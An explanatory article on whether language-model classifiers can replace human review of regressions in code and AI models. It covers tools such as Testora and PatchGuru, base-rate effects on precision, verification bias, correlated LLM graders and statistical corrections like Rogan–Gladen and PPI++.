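# Can language-model classifiers replace human review of regressions in software and AI models?

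## What a regression is and what the classifier has to decide

A regression occurs when a change unintentionally worsens behaviour that worked before. The term comes from software engineering, where a programmer who speeds up one function may cause another to start returning wrong results. AI models regress too, as when the new version of a chatbot gives a bad answer to a question the old version handled well. Regression testing means checking for regressions after each change, traditionally by rerunning a stored set of tests with known correct answers.

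In most large software projects, programmers propose changes through pull requests, each containing a set of code changes, a title and a description. Before anyone merges a pull request into the main code, automated tests run on it and other programmers review it, then approve it or send it back. Part of their job is to notice anything the change does that its author did not intend. Developers have begun to use language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, for that part. A classifier here is a language model that uses a prompt and a set of rules to label a change as a regression or as harmless.

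### The oracle problem

Differential testing runs the same inputs on two versions of a program and compares the outputs. Any difference in the outputs is a behavioural difference, intended or not. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) runs each test on the old and new code and counts a behavioural difference if neither run fails but the outputs differ, if only one run fails, or if both fail with different types of error. To keep out noise, it strips incidental details such as timestamps from the outputs. It also reruns every test on both versions and discards the test if either version gives a different result the second time.

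A computer can do all of this without judgement. This establishes that behaviour changed, but not whether it should have. To decide that, a tester needs a test oracle, which is a way to determine the correct output. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that checks for leap years. For 1900 it returns "false", which is correct because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. The tester needs a source for this rule to judge the output. Testers call the difficulty of determining correct outputs the oracle problem. For most real programs, nobody has worked them out in advance, and doing so by hand takes a lot of effort.

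A simple way to test for regressions is to treat the old version's behaviour as correct. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) describes this "regression oracle" as the rule that any change should preserve the previous version's behaviour. The rule suits pure code clean-up but little else. As *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) points out, most changes are supposed to alter behaviour, for instance by fixing a bug or adding a feature. A tool that reported every difference would overwhelm its users with false alarms. The rule also preserves any errors already in the old version.

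A language model can supply a verdict where the regression oracle cannot, but it does not solve the oracle problem. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of test oracles built with language models and found that just over half of the systems reached their verdicts without a specification. They argue that the common phrase "LLM as a judge" describes how a verdict is produced but not why anyone should trust it. The model may be relying on a written requirement, on criteria that a person supplied, or only on what it learned in training. Their test is to ask what someone would cite to defend the verdict. For a code change, the obvious candidate is the author's description of its purpose.

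### Two changes to SciPy

Pradel explains the tool Testora with two pull requests from SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing. Testora's classifier uses the text of a pull request as its oracle, the standard for judging whether code behaves correctly.

One of them concerned `differential_entropy`, which, according to SciPy's documentation, estimates the differential entropy of a distribution from a sample (roughly, how spread out the distribution is). The only purpose given in the title and one-line description was to add "array API support", which lets a function accept arrays from libraries other than SciPy's usual one and should not change the mathematics. Testora's test called the function with fourteen whole numbers between 1 and 11. The function returned 2.3588 before the change and 2.5285 afterwards, about 7% more.

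Nothing crashed, and both numbers look plausible to anyone without the formula at hand. The classifier correctly labelled the difference unintended, because the pull request contained nothing about a new way of calculating entropy. SciPy's developers had merged the change without noticing the problem. When Pradel reported it, they confirmed that the function gave wrong results for integer inputs and fixed it. The release notes for SciPy 1.15.0 list the original change, the bug report and the fix together, so the error apparently never reached a stable release.

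The other pull request changed `logsumexp`, which raises *e* to the power of each number in a list, adds up the results and takes the logarithm of the sum. Its author wanted to "improve precision when one element is much bigger than the rest". For the list 1, 2, 3, the output went from 3.4076059644443806 to 3.40760596444438, a difference of less than one part in a thousand trillion. The classifier labelled the change intended, and SciPy's release notes present the added precision as an improvement.

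A shift of any size can be a regression or an intended change, depending on what the pull request was meant to do. If the entropy pull request had proposed a better estimator, 2.5285 might have been the intended result. If the `logsumexp` author had promised only to tidy some comments, even a change in the last digit would need explaining. The correct labels would change even though the outputs stayed the same. The `logsumexp` label is also a little less certain than it looks. The author described a case where one element is much bigger than the rest, which isn't true of the test's list 1, 2, 3, so somebody has to judge that a change in rounding on other inputs is an expected side effect.

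Whether a change was intended also doesn't determine whether it made anything worse. Pradel found pull requests that repaired a bug by accident. In pandas, a data analysis library, a change meant only to make grouping faster also stopped the function from failing when the grouping column contained missing values. That effect was unintended but plainly not a regression. An intended change can also cause problems for users. SciPy 1.15.0 deliberately changed one spline function to always return an array, where it had sometimes returned a plain number, and programs that relied on the plain number may break. Classifying differences as "intended" or "unintended" is therefore a slightly different task from deciding whether anything got worse, and scores for the two tasks are not easily combined.

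People don't always agree on the label either. Harman and colleagues consider it unreasonable to assume a single true oracle for a piece of software, because engineers may disagree about what behaviour is correct. For practical purposes, they let the pull request's author decide. This disagreement matters because any test of a classifier compares its output with labels that a person wrote.

### How the problem changes for AI models

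Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, studied regression testing for applications built on a language model that another company runs. The provider may update the model silently and make an application worse even though the application's own code hasn't changed. Using toxicity detection as their case, they argued that regression testing needs fundamental changes here because correctness means something different, small changes in a prompt's wording can change the result, and the same input does not always produce the same output.

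A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, which undermines the basic comparison between versions. Hu and colleagues can discard any test that gives two different results on the same version, but that filter would remove almost every test of a chatbot writing free text. A tester has to run each prompt several times and determine statistically whether the new version fails *more often*, which takes many more runs.

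In ordinary software, one failing regression test reliably indicates a fault. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, argue that this does not hold for systems built on language models, because a new version can be more accurate overall and still fail on cases that the old one got right. For example, if the new version gains 60 of 1,000 test questions and loses 40, its score rises by two percentage points. Some of the 40 losses may be due to chance, but others may all belong to one topic on which the model has got worse, and the overall score would hide that. Muse and colleagues favour testing at a level between single cases and the overall score. They divide the test set into slices of similar cases and count a regression when performance on at least one slice falls below a threshold, such as the old version's level.

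There is also rarely a single right answer to compare with. Two summaries of the same document can differ in every sentence and both be good. Developers therefore often use a grader, a language model that scores outputs or picks the better of two, but graders have biases.

Intent is also harder to determine for AI models than in the SciPy examples, where the decision depended entirely on it. A pull request covers a few functions and has a stated purpose, but a new model version can alter the response to any prompt, and its release notes describe the changes only in general terms. If a company promises fewer needless refusals and the model now answers a question about drug doses that it used to decline, there is usually no written record of whether anyone intended that. The problem is greatest when the underlying model changes. It is smaller when a developer edits a prompt to make replies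 shorter, because a classifier can read that purpose much as it would in a pull request.

### Finding, labelling and ranking

A language model can do three different jobs in this work, and success at one is weak evidence about the others.

Finding means producing the behavioural differences. DiffTestGen, a tool by Hu and colleagues, has a language model write tests aimed at the changed lines. Those lines are often in a private function, which outside code is not supposed to call, so the tool traces the calls back to a public function through which a test can reach them. It then shows the model which changed lines the tests have not yet run, and the model tries again. DiffTestGen exposed behavioural differences in 78.2% of 463 pull requests. This figure covers only finding, and Hu and colleagues connected the tool to Testora for the verdicts. Finding still limits the verdicts, because a classifier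 can't flag a difference that no test exposed.

In labelling, the classifier receives a difference and any evidence of whether it was intended, then decides whether it is a regression. The two SciPy cases involved labelling.

Ranking orders changes or groups of cases (slices) so that people or machines examine the most suspicious ones first. CASPER, the system that Muse and colleagues propose, runs a few representative cases from each slice on the new version and sorts the slices by how likely they are to have regressed. Its predictions come from a separate statistical model that learns from logs of the system's work, but a language model's scores could be used instead. Ranking doesn't determine whether any item has regressed, so someone still has to decide how far down the list to go.

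### What "replace" can mean

The claim that a classifier can replace human review can also mean several things. In the most literal sense, no person reviews the change, and whether it goes in depends only on the classifier's label. In another arrangement, people review only the cases that the classifier flags. This is a form of triage, which means using a classifier to decide which changes people review and in what order. In the mildest arrangement, a person reviews every change with the classifier's output at hand, so the classifier saves some effort but the person remains fully responsible.

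The consequences of a mistake depend on how the classifier is used. If it wrongly flags a good change, full automation blocks the change, while under triage a reviewer spends a few minutes checking it. If it wrongly passes a regression, full automation and triage do equally badly because no one sees the case. Only a person who reviews every change can catch the error, and only if they don't rely too heavily on the classifier's output.

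The systems already mentioned keep people involved. Testora gives developers a report on each difference it flags, including a test that reproduces the difference. At Meta, engineers review the tests that language models write, and Harman and colleagues call the engineers the "final arbiters" of which tests go into production.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a classifier examines 200 behavioural differences, of which 20 are regressions. The numbers are invented.

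| | Regression | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as a regression | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Labelled harmless | 8 | 162 | 170 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The 18 harmless differences that the classifier flagged are false alarms. The 8 regressions that it labelled harmless are misses. The base rate, the share of regressions among everything examined, is 20 out of 200, or 10%. Precision, the share of flagged differences that are regressions, is 12 out of 30, or 40%. Recall, the share of regressions that the classifier flags, is 12 out of 20, or 60%.

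Researchers often fold precision and recall into one number, F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.48

Plain accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, would be 174 out of 200, or 87%. That sounds impressive until one notices that labelling everything harmless would score 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement between two sets of labels, *p*<sub>o</sub>, with the agreement *p*<sub>e</sub> that would arise by chance if each side kept its own proportions of labels but assigned them at random:

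κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

The classifier flags 15% of cases and 10% are regressions, so *p*<sub>e</sub> = 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.78, and κ = (0.87 − 0.78) / 0.22 ≈ 0.41. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A classifier that labelled everything harmless would score 0. Kappa works equally well for two human reviewers, so we can use it to test whether a classifier disagrees with people more than people disagree with each other.

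Harman and colleagues advise against F1 because it treats precision and recall as though one could trade them at a fixed rate. A classifier with 60% precision and 40% recall has the same F1 of 0.48 as the one in the table, but on these 200 cases it would miss 12 regressions instead of 8 and raise about 5 false alarms instead of 18. They prefer to fix a minimum precision, such as 80%, which allows at most one false alarm for every four real catches, and report the recall achievable at that level. They argue that engineers abandon a tool that wastes their time, whereas low recall is less of a risk to its adoption. This seems right for a tool that adds to existing checks, but it is much less convincing for one that replaces them, because no other check would catch the regressions it misses.

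Recall is also harder to measure than precision. Precision can be measured by checking the flagged cases, but measuring recall directly would require a complete list of regressions, including those nobody has noticed. Harman and colleagues suggest estimating recall by planting artificial faults in the code and counting how many the tests catch, or by counting the faults that later turn up in production. The second method gives only a minimum number of misses, because some faults stay hidden in production too.

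## What error rates mean when regressions are rare

A classifier's precision depends partly on how common regressions are. The same classifier can have high precision on a test set where a third of the changes are regressions and low precision on a project where only one in a hundred is.

Let *r* stand for recall, *b* for the base rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless differences that the classifier flags. Flagged regressions then make up a share *r* × *b* of all differences, and flagged harmless differences make up *f* × (1 − *b*). Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives precision. This is Bayes' rule:

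precision = *r* × *b* / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

A labelled test in *Testora* (2025) implies a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 7.9%. This example applies those rates to 1,000 behavioural differences.

| | 50 regressions | 10 regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Regressions caught | 30 | 6 |
| Regressions missed | 20 | 4 |
| False alarms | 75 | 78 |
| Precision | 29% | 7% |
| Share of "harmless" labels that are right | 97.8% | 99.6% |
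| Accuracy | 90.5% | 91.8% |
| Accuracy of labelling everything harmless | 95% | 99% |

The classifier is the same in both columns. The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all the differences are harmless in both columns, but there are far fewer regressions to catch when they are rare, so a larger share of the alarms are false.

Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that a flagged difference is a regression equal the odds before flagging multiplied by *r*/*f*, which is about 7.6 here. With 50 regressions, flagging raises the odds from 1 to 19 to 0.4 to 1, which gives the 29% precision in the table. To reach the 80% precision that Harman and colleagues suggest as a minimum, *r*/*f* would have to be 76. At 60% recall, this requires a false-alarm rate of 0.8%, a tenth of the present rate. With 10 regressions, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.15%.

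Other tasks show the same effect. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models at spotting invented references in scientific papers. If 2% of references are invented, only about 16% of the flags from the best independent model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, are correct. Varying the base rate between 1% and 5% barely changed the ranking of the models, which depends on *r*/*f*. A comparison on a test set rich in errors can therefore pick the right classifier and still overstate the share of its flags that will be correct in use. According to *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), developers at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, found that a false-alarm rate of 1% overwhelmed the analysts once real failures had become rare.

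Accuracy is misleading here too, and so is the classifier's precision on harmless changes, which is the share of its "harmless" labels that are right. With 50 regressions, this precision is 97.8%, but a classifier that flagged differences at random would score 95%. A better measure is how far the rate of regressions among dismissed cases falls below the rate among all cases. Here it falls from 5% to 2.2%, so the classifier has removed a little over half of the risk that a dismissed case is a regression.

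Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing graders by Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate. J does not change with the base rate, and it is 0 for a classifier that labels everything harmless. Here J is 0.60 − 0.079 = 0.52. They want to estimate how common a behaviour is, and J is better suited to that than to producing a queue of cases for people to read. A classifier with 70% recall and a 17.9% false-alarm rate has the same J, but with 50 regressions it would raise 170 false alarms instead of 75.

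### Why recall stays unknown

A developer who reads only the 105 flagged differences finds 30 regressions. The other 895 might contain 2 more or 200, but recall calculated from the checked cases alone would be 30 out of 30 either way.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above a threshold, so there is little information on how many men below it have cancer. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

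Checking flagged and dismissed changes by different standards also distorts the result. Engineers might examine each flagged change closely but count a dismissed change as harmless if nobody complains. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better standard for positive results than for negative ones makes a test's recall and false-alarm rate look better than they are.

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains the usual remedy, which Begg and Greenes devised. It takes the proportion of true cases among the people whom doctors checked and applies it to unchecked people with the same test result. This works only if someone has checked some of the negatives. Suppose a developer reads 100 of the 895 dismissed differences, chosen at random, and finds 2 regressions. That suggests about 18 misses in all and a recall of 63%. If the sample had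 contained one regression, the estimated recall would have been 77%, and with four it would have been 46%. The PSA paper found in simulations that such corrections are inadequate when there are few misses to count, so a firm estimate requires a much larger sample.

### When to dismiss a case unread

Whether a 2.2% risk is acceptable depends on what a miss costs. If a review always reveals a regression, then leaving a case unread makes sense only when

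probability of regression × cost of a miss < cost of a review

If a review costs $10 and a missed regression costs $5,000, dismissing a case unread saves money only when its probability of being a regression is below 10/5,000, or 0.2%. In the example, the expected loss per dismissed case is about $112 with 50 regressions and about $22 with 10, both more than the cost of a review. This classifier would save money only with fewer than five regressions per 1,000 differences. With 50, it would need a recall of about 96.5% at the same false-alarm rate for dismissal to save money.

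With 50 regressions per 1,000 cases, reading everything costs $10,000. Reading only the flagged cases costs $1,050, but the 20 misses cost another $100,000. Having no review at all would cost $250,000, so the classifier is worth adding to a process that has no reviewers, but not worth using to replace reviewers who read everything. With only 2 regressions per 1,000, replacing them does save money, because reading the flagged cases costs about $4,800 including misses, less than half as much as reading everything.

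By the same rule, flags can be worth reading even when precision is low. At 7% precision, the expected loss from a flagged case is still about $350, so at these prices it is worth spending $10 to read it. But engineers who find nothing in thirteen of every fourteen flagged cases may stop looking, a problem that Harman and colleagues raise.

The prices here are invented, and the calculation simplifies in two ways that matter. First, it ignores that reviewers also miss regressions. If a review catches only half of them, it is worth half as much and the threshold rises to 0.4%. Second, 2.2% is an average over all the dismissed cases. A change to a comment and a change to payment code may both be labeled "harmless", but they differ in the probability of a regression and the cost of missing one. A team that can estimate both for each case should apply the rule case by case.

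### Why more graders soon stop helping

Running several classifiers and dismissing a difference only if none of them flags it can raise recall. If their errors were independent, four classifiers like the one above would miss 0.4<sup>4</sup> of the regressions, or 2.6%. They would also flag 28% of the harmless differences, but the risk among the dismissed cases would fall to 0.19%, just under the threshold. The calculation fails if the classifiers tend to miss the same regressions. If every available model misses the same fifth of the regressions, adding more models cannot raise recall above 80%.

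Averaging scores runs into the same problem. Suppose each of *k* graders has an error with variance σ², and any two of the errors have correlation ρ. The sum of the errors contains *k* variances of σ² and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the average:

variance = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*)

Adding graders shrinks the second term towards zero and leaves the first unchanged. Equivalently, *k* correlated graders reduce the variance as much as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent ones would, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ.

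*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured ρ, the average correlation between graders' errors, for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. ρ was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent graders. The first five were already equivalent to 1.96, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent voters.

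Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 graders on the same kind of task and still got only about two effective votes. Better models do not necessarily help. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which reduces the three to 1.4 effective votes. The three models come from different companies, so using several suppliers does not guarantee independent errors.

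The effective number measures how much averaging reduces random error, but it does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to label products for online shops, 21 grader configurations were worth about 2.6 votes, yet the panel beat every member. In Kohli's tests, however, the best single model matched or beat the panel. The choice of members seems to matter more than their number. When Li and colleagues replaced up to two of the strongest models in small panels with weaker ones that made different mistakes, the panels became more diverse and slightly more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that mixing leading models with small open ones added independent evidence, although on one of their two datasets a majority vote of the three leading models alone was more accurate.

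Correlation can also make a difference between two versions look more certain than it is. If ten graders each judge the same 100 cases, there are 1,000 votes but only 100 cases. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 cases. In up to 28% of the samples, the result was statistically significant when each vote counted as a separate observation but not when each case did.

### Correcting an estimated rate

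A team may only want to know how many outputs got worse, not which ones, for example when deciding whether to release a new chatbot. The grader's errors are then easier to deal with, because people can label a small sample and use it to correct the total, though not the individual labels.

In the example with 50 regressions, the grader flags 10.5% of the differences, about twice the true rate of 5%. The share that it flags is *p* = *r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*). Solving for *b* gives the formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

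*b* = (*p* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*) = (0.105 − 0.079) / (0.60 − 0.079) = 0.05

The denominator is Youden's J. When a grader's J is low, the formula magnifies any error in the other numbers, and when J = 0 the formula is undefined. To estimate *r* and *f*, people have to label a sample of cases that the grader has also labelled.

Prediction-powered inference takes the grader's rate on a large set and adds the human rate minus the grader's rate on a small random sample that people also label. If people label 200 differences from the example, they should find about 10 regressions where the grader flags 21. The correction is (10 − 21)/200, or −5.5 percentage points, which lowers the grader's rate of 10.5% to an estimated 5%. A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader's labels less weight when they are only loosely related to the human labels.

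All these methods give 5% on average, but a single estimate is likely to be further off with some than with others. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error, assuming that humans label 200 randomly chosen cases and the grader labels an unlimited number of others.

| Method | Estimate and margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5% ± 3.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5% ± 7.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5% ± 4.2 points |
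| PPI++ | 5% ± 2.8 points |

Two of the three corrections do worse than using the human labels alone, and the third does barely better. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives when the Rogan–Gladen estimate beats human labels alone. The estimate does best when about half the cases are positive, but even then a grader that is equally accurate on positive and negative cases must label more than 85% of each correctly. By the paper's formula, the requirement rises to about 96% when only 5% of cases are positive. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None met the condition there, though one did on an easier benchmark.

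Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled sample resembles the cases of interest, but teams often collect extra regressions to have enough to study. If half of the labelled sample were regressions, the correction in the example would be +16 points and the estimate would be about 27%. Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen formula still works despite this mismatch, as long as the grader's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same.

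That condition often fails when comparing two models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had graders mark the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but with Mistral Large as the grader, the raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with one set of human labels for both models, put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The grader's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. If Gemma had been a new version of Qwen, a real improvement would have looked like a large regression. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

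Fiedler recommends that anyone publishing grader-based results state whether they corrected the results and whether the compared models shared human labels, and report the grader's recall, false-alarm rate and J on each model, with confidence intervals. If J is low or differs between the models, they should weaken the claim rather than look for a formula that gives a better result. On mathematics questions, sharing labels produced a false gap of 9 points between two nearly equal models, even though the interval for the difference in J included zero. This is a reason to label outputs from both the old and the new version in regression testing. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the grader's error rates into the estimate, with a version that lets them vary between groups of outputs.

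### How many labels a grader can save

The small gain from PPI++ in the example is not the fault of that method. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that under certain conditions no unbiased method can do better. Their theorem concerns a model whose outputs are each right or wrong. People have judged a random sample of the outputs, and a grader has judged that sample and many more. If ρ is now the correlation between the grader's labels and the human ones, the grader can at best multiply the effective number of human labels by

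1 / (1 − ρ²)

If the grader agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right, ρ² is at most one half. Even unlimited grader labels can then at most double the value of the human labels, so people still have to label at least half as many examples as they would without the grader.

The second condition applies to rare regressions as well as to the newest AI models, which are often better than the models that grade them. For regressions, "the output is right" becomes "the difference is harmless", which is true of 95% of the differences in the example. The classifier agrees with the true labels 90.5% of the time, which is below 95%, so the theorem applies. Here ρ² is only 0.14 and the multiplier is 1.16, so 200 human labels combined with the classifier are about as informative as 232 human labels alone. A far better classifier that caught all 50 regressions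 and raised only 50 false alarms would agree with the true labels 95% of the time and reach a multiplier of 1.9. A classifier can exceed the limit only if it makes fewer mistakes than there are regressions.

The proof also assumes that the human labels are correct, that the labelled cases are a random sample, and that the method uses only the labels, not the content of the cases. It applies only to estimating an overall rate. It does not limit how much reading time a triage system can save by selecting 105 of 1,000 cases for people to review, though such a system misses some regressions.

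In experiments on a multiple-choice test and on chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found multipliers below two in almost every case, and often well below. The exception was when leading models graded a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Letting the grader give a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat, but they proved that a similar limit applies to prediction-powered inference with such scores.

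Later work mostly relaxes the assumptions. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes methods that use earlier results to choose which cases people label next, so the sample is no longer simply random. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the correction formulas and favours PPI++ over Rogan–Gladen for its smaller variance, but improved formulas of this kind are still subject to the ceiling. Dorner and colleagues considered dividing the cases into groups and sampling each separately, but this rarely gained more than a factor of two over doing the same with human labels alone.

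The clearest way to raise this limit is to use a more accurate grader. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit rises from two to four. That is plausible where judging is much easier than doing the task, as when the new version of a program crashes on an input that the old one handled and the pull request described only code cleanup. It is harder to achieve as regressions become rarer. With 10 regressions in 1,000 differences, the classifier would have to be right more than 99% of the time for the limit to rise above two.

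## Tests on labelled code changes

Researchers have used two kinds of test to measure how well classifiers judge code changes. In a labelled test, they compare the classifier's labels with answers that people have already settled. In a field test, they run a tool on recent pull requests and check by hand what it flags, which measures the tool's precision but not how much it misses. Much of this work builds on Testora, which uses the text of a pull request as its oracle.

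### How Testora reaches a verdict

Testora skips pull requests that change only tests, documentation or configuration, and those that change more than three main source files. In one experiment Pradel gave it 1,274 merged pull requests from four Python libraries (Keras, Marshmallow, pandas and SciPy), and it skipped 749.

For each remaining pull request, a language model receives the edits and the names of the changed functions. It writes ten short programs that use those functions in ordinary ways and ten that test corner cases. The model does this twice, once with all the edits and once with only those to the main source code. Removing duplicates and programs that call private functions leaves about 30 tests per pull request.

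Testora runs each test on the old and the new version and keeps the tests whose outputs differ. If both versions raise an exception, it discards the test because the test has probably misused the library. It reruns the remaining tests to remove unstable results and cuts lines from the end of each test for as long as the difference persists. For old pull requests, it also drops any difference that later changes have altered. In the experiment, 100 of the 525 pull requests showed a difference.

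A language model then receives the test, both outputs, the documentation of the functions involved and everything written in the pull request, including the discussion. It answers five questions, giving its reasoning before each answer:

1. Is the difference noteworthy, or is it a minor matter such as formatting or the wording of an error message?
2. Is it likely to come from randomness?
3. Does the test use only the library's public functions?
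4. Does the test pass inputs that the documentation allows?
5. Does the new output match what the developer intended?

Testora flags a difference only if all five answers count against it. One answer in its favour is enough for dismissal.

### Over-flagging and the price of reducing it

In the *Testora* paper, Pradel labelled 164 differences that the tool had exposed, 139 as intended and 25 as unintended. He compared the five questions with a prompt that asked only whether the difference was intended. The results vary greatly between versions of the paper.

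| Model and prompt | July 2025 version: precision / recall | Another version: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one question | 49% / 80% | 24% / 91% |
| GPT-4o-mini, five questions | 55% / 67% | 58% / 60% |
| GPT-4o, one question | 80% / 64% | 40% / 72% |

The 164 labels go with the July version. The other version must have used different cases or left some out, because its recall of 91% can't come from a whole number of hits out of 25.

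In both versions, GPT-4o-mini flags too many intended changes when it gets only the plain question. At 24% precision, about three in four flags are wrong. The question itself causes some of these errors. For example, a function that accepts only numbers may now fail in a new way when a test passes it text. Nobody intended that change, so "unintended" is a fair answer, but no developer would want a report about it. Pull requests also rarely list every side effect that their authors would accept, and a model can easily mistake an omission for a lack of intent. The four extra questions give the model other grounds for dismissing such cases.

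Asking five questions also gives the model more chances to dismiss a real regression. If it answered each question about a real regression correctly 92% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all five right only 66% of the time.

Switching to five questions reduces false alarms but adds misses, and the ratio differs between the versions. In the July figures, for every 100 unintended differences, the change avoids about 28 false alarms and adds 13 misses, or roughly two false alarms avoided per extra miss. In the other version, it avoids about 245 and adds 31, or about eight per extra miss. If a review costs $10 and a missed regression costs $5,000, as in the earlier example, the change would cost more than it saves in both versions. Eight to one could still be worthwhile for an optional tool that engineers will turn off if it annoys them.

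In the July version, GPT-4o did better with the plain question than GPT-4o-mini did with all five, catching 16 of the 25 unintended differences and raising about 4 false alarms. So over-flagging may partly be a weakness of small models that careful prompting hides, although GPT-4o's 40% precision in the other version doesn't fit that explanation. All these figures are imprecise. With 25 unintended differences, each one changes recall by four percentage points, and catching 16 is compatible with a true recall of about 45% to 80%. Some of the 25 may also be accidental improvements, which Testora's labels do not separate from regressions.

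The earlier base-rate calculation hardly depends on which version's figures it uses. With five questions, the July figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 10%, so a flag multiplies the odds of an unintended change by about 7, close to the 7.6 used in that calculation.

### What Testora's flags turned up

Over about six months, Pradel ran Testora on batches of recent pull requests and inspected what it flagged. He found 19 regressions, all of which had passed the projects' test suites. One pull request in Keras, a deep learning library, was meant to speed up a function that checks whether the right answer is among a model's top guesses. The faster code treated "not a number", the marker for an undefined result, as a very large probability, so the function returned wrong answers. Another pull request, made to prepare SciPy for graphics processors, caused a Fourier transform function to fail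 on ordinary Python lists.

Developers had already fixed six of the 19 on their own. Pradel reported the other 13. By July 2025, developers had confirmed 11 and fixed nine. They chose not to fix one confirmed bug because it would rarely occur and the fix would affect a lot of code.

Testora also flagged 11 pull requests that had fixed a bug by accident, like the pandas change described earlier. These made up more than a third of its 30 useful reports. Maintainers may want to mention such fixes in release notes, but a system that blocked every unintended change would have held them up along with the 19 regressions.

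Hu and colleagues later tried the same classifier on 70 pull requests in which DiffTestGen had exposed differences that Testora's own tests had missed. They sampled up to five tests from each pull request, 248 in all. Using GPT-5-mini, the classifier flagged seven pull requests. Five contained real regressions, two of which the developers had already found and fixed. Hu and colleagues did not check the 63 pull requests that the classifier passed, so the recall is unknown. With only seven flagged cases, the true precision could easily be 40% or 90%. But at least five regressions had escaped Testora because none of its tests exposed them.

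### PatchGuru: writing the intention as code

Testora's interpretation of the developer's intention exists only in the model's answers, so nobody can run or correct it. *PatchGuru* (Le-Cong, Le and colleagues, 2026) instead has a model turn the intention into executable checks. For example, if a change is meant to make a function return one more than before, the check requires the new output to equal the old output plus one for each test input. The checks can also cover behaviour that should stay the same.

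One pull request for Marshmallow, a library that converts and validates data, was supposed to make a validator accept file addresses without a host name. PatchGuru first checked addresses starting with "file://", which worked. It then broadened the checks and tried "FILE://", which the new code still rejected. Testora could not have found this, because the old and new versions both reject "FILE://" addresses. The fault is an incomplete improvement rather than a regression as defined here, since the uppercase form had never worked.

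Le-Cong and colleagues ran PatchGuru with GPT-5-mini on 400 merged pull requests from the same four libraries, each changing exactly one function. It produced working checks for 336 and raised 39 warnings. The researchers inspected the warnings themselves and judged 24 correct, a precision of 62%. In seven of the 24, the change behaved as desired but its description did not match. The other 17 identified faults in the code, 12 of which were still present and had not been reported. Maintainers confirmed all 12.

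When a check fails, a model reviews the failure before PatchGuru warns anyone. Without this step, the tool would have raised 195 warnings instead of 39. Le-Cong and colleagues read 20 of the dismissed warnings and found 19 false alarms and one real bug. They estimate that the unfiltered tool would have found 25 bugs, only one more than the filtered one. That estimate seems low, because one real bug in 20 would mean about eight among the 156 dismissed warnings, unless the bug came from a project with very few dismissed warnings. A sample of 20 also can't rule out 30 or more. The review clearly removes many false alarms, but how many real bugs it dismisses is much less certain than the paper's estimate suggests.

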